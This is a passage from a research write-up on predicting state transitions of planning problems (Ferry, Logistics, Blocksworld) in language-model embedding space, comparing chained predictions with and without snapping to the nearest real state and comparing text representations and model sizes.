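Shlomi and colleagues also chained predictions on seen problems. In one version, they use the network's raw output as the input for the next step. In the other, they first "snap" the output, replacing it with the nearest embedding of a real state. The table shows how often the true state ranked first among 1,000 candidates, averaged over all steps.

| Input to each step | Ferry | Logistics | Blocksworld |
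|---|---|---|---|
| True current state | 95.3% | 74.9% | 80.3% |
| Own prediction, snapped | 94.2% | 69.0% | 78.4% |
| Own prediction, not snapped | 68.3% | 40.0% | 59.6% |

The averages understate the difference because they include the first step, which always starts from the true state. In Ferry, the network was right 94.4% of the time with snapping and 52.4% without it at the second step, and 92.4% and 20.9% at the third. Without snapping, the cosine similarity between the prediction and the nearest real state fell from 1.00 at the start to 0.83 after one step and about 0.55 after that.

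A prediction can thus be close enough to the right state to identify it and still be a poor starting point for the next prediction. The same may be true of the containers, where Yang's second map is applied to a predicted activation that may not resemble any the model produces. The two-step errors in Qwen3-4B were measured without snapping, so we can't tell from them how much snapping would help. It could help only if the nearest real activation were the right one, and that activation would have to be in the list of candidates. The plans in Ferry were short, averaging 2.2 steps, so snapping has not been shown to work over long chains.

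### Changing only the representation

Shlomi and colleagues' choice of text representation made almost no difference on seen problems. With every one they tried, the right state was in the top five more than 99.8% of the time. On unseen problems, the same network did much better with counts of short character sequences than with the Llama-3.3-70B embeddings, so the embeddings are the main limit there.

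This comparison favours the character counts because every description comes from a fixed template, so an action changes only a few phrases. In ordinary prose, where the same fact can be worded in many ways, the character counts might lose their advantage.

Larger language models helped, but not enough to close the gap. Across all nine domains, top-five accuracy on unseen problems rose from 26.8% with a 110-million-parameter model to 54.6% with Llama-3.3-70B. Adapting the language model itself also helped. On a harder test, in which every state of the domain was a candidate, the smaller model BGE-M3 ranked the true state first for 3.8% of queries on unseen problems, and for 9.3% after the researchers trained a small set of additional weights in it to make transitions predictable.
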